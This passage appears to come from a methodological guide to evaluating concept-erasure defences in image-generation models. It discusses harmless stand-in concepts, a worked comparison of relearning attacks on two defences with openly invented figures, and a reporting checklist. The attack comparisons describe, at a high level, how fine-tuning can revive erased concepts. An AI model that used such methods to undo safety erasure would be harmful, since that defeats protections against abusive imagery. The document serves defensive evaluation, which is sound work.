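Researchers can develop attacks and compare defences without making harmful pictures by testing on harmless concepts, such as golf balls and painters' styles. Such substitutes are essential where the real test material would be illegal. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) replaces the illegal concept with children wearing glasses, a harmless concept that, like the real target, combines a subject with an attribute.

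A stand-in should resemble the real target in ways that affect erasure, such as how broad the concept is and whether it appears in images unprompted. Golf balls are a poor match for nudity in both respects. The *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* leaves out everyday objects as too general to be realistic targets. Because revival varies so much between concepts, a defence's success on several stand-ins supports a claim about those concepts but only suggests that the defence will work on the real target.

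The same caution applies to models. Mansi and colleagues leave newer models such as SDXL to future work, while Komaei Koma and colleagues tested their erasure method on four. An evaluator who moves to a flow-matching model has to replace the denoising loss with that model's own training loss and redesign any attack that relied on the old one. Step counts are also hard to compare between models of different sizes. The ratio $S(r)$ is a better basis because each model has its own control.

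### A worked comparison

Suppose an evaluator tests two defences, M and N, that have each erased golf balls from the same base model. The figures are invented. Each fine-tuning run lasts 1,000 steps. The table gives the share of 400 fresh images that show a golf ball after the strongest run that kept FID at 22 or below.

| Attack (invented figures) | Configurations tried | M | N |
|---|---|---|---|
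| Benign fine-tuning | 1 | 3% | 9% |
| Standard relearning | 1 | 12% | 28% |
| Swept settings | 9 | 21% | 35% |
| Modified loss, one stage | 30 | 31% | 36% |
| Plain loss, staged | 30 | 27% | 35% |
| Modified loss, staged | 30 | 62% | 37% |
| Control: plain loss, one stage | 30 | 24% | 36% |

M does better than N on the first five attacks, and its average over all six is 26%, compared with 30% for N. N does better in the worst case, with 37% compared with 62% for M. Sampling error is about five points either way for each score, too little to explain the worst-case gap. Another configuration of the last attack brought golf balls back in 81% of M's images, but it doesn't count because it raised FID to 44.

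Comparing each attack with the control shows how much each change helps the attacker. Against M, the control reaches 24%. The modified loss adds 7 points, staging adds 3, and the two together add 38, which is 28 more than the sum of their separate gains. Against N, no attack beats the control by more than a point.

The ranking also depends on the budget, here counted over the relearning attacks in the order listed:

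| Total training steps, failed runs included | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case for M | 12% | 21% | 62% |
| Worst case for N | 28% | 35% | 37% |

Once somebody publishes the winning attack, even a weak attacker can repeat it in a single run, so M's worst case at 1,000 steps is then also 62%. A developer who expects only weak attackers therefore has less reason to prefer M.

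Finally, suppose the strongest attack on each defence brings a model that never learned golf balls to 33% in the same number of steps. N is then almost as hard to retrain as that model, while M's weights still make retraining much easier.

### Reporting checklist

- The threat model: the attacker's access, knowledge of the defence and concept, and whether he has the original model.
- The full budget, including failed runs, and the cost of repeating the winning run alone.
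- Revival and image quality for the original model, the erased model and every attacked checkpoint.
- Benign fine-tuning results, kept apart from attack results, with the source and screening of the images.
- For each designed attack, the assumption it targets and evidence that it broke that assumption.
- Proof that every attack works on a plainly erased model.
- Runs with the plain loss and with shuffled data, at equal budget and with equal tuning.
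- Who chose the unseen attacks, and when.
- The worst-case curve, with the quality floor, and with separate prompts for choosing attacks and for reporting them.
- Results for a model that never learned the concept, or the reason there is none.
- Detector error rates on the attacked models' own pictures, with unusable images counted separately.
- Numbers of prompts, images per prompt, and seeds for erasure, attack and generation, with confidence limits even when the count is zero.
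- The base models and any stand-in concepts, and how each stand-in resembles the real target.
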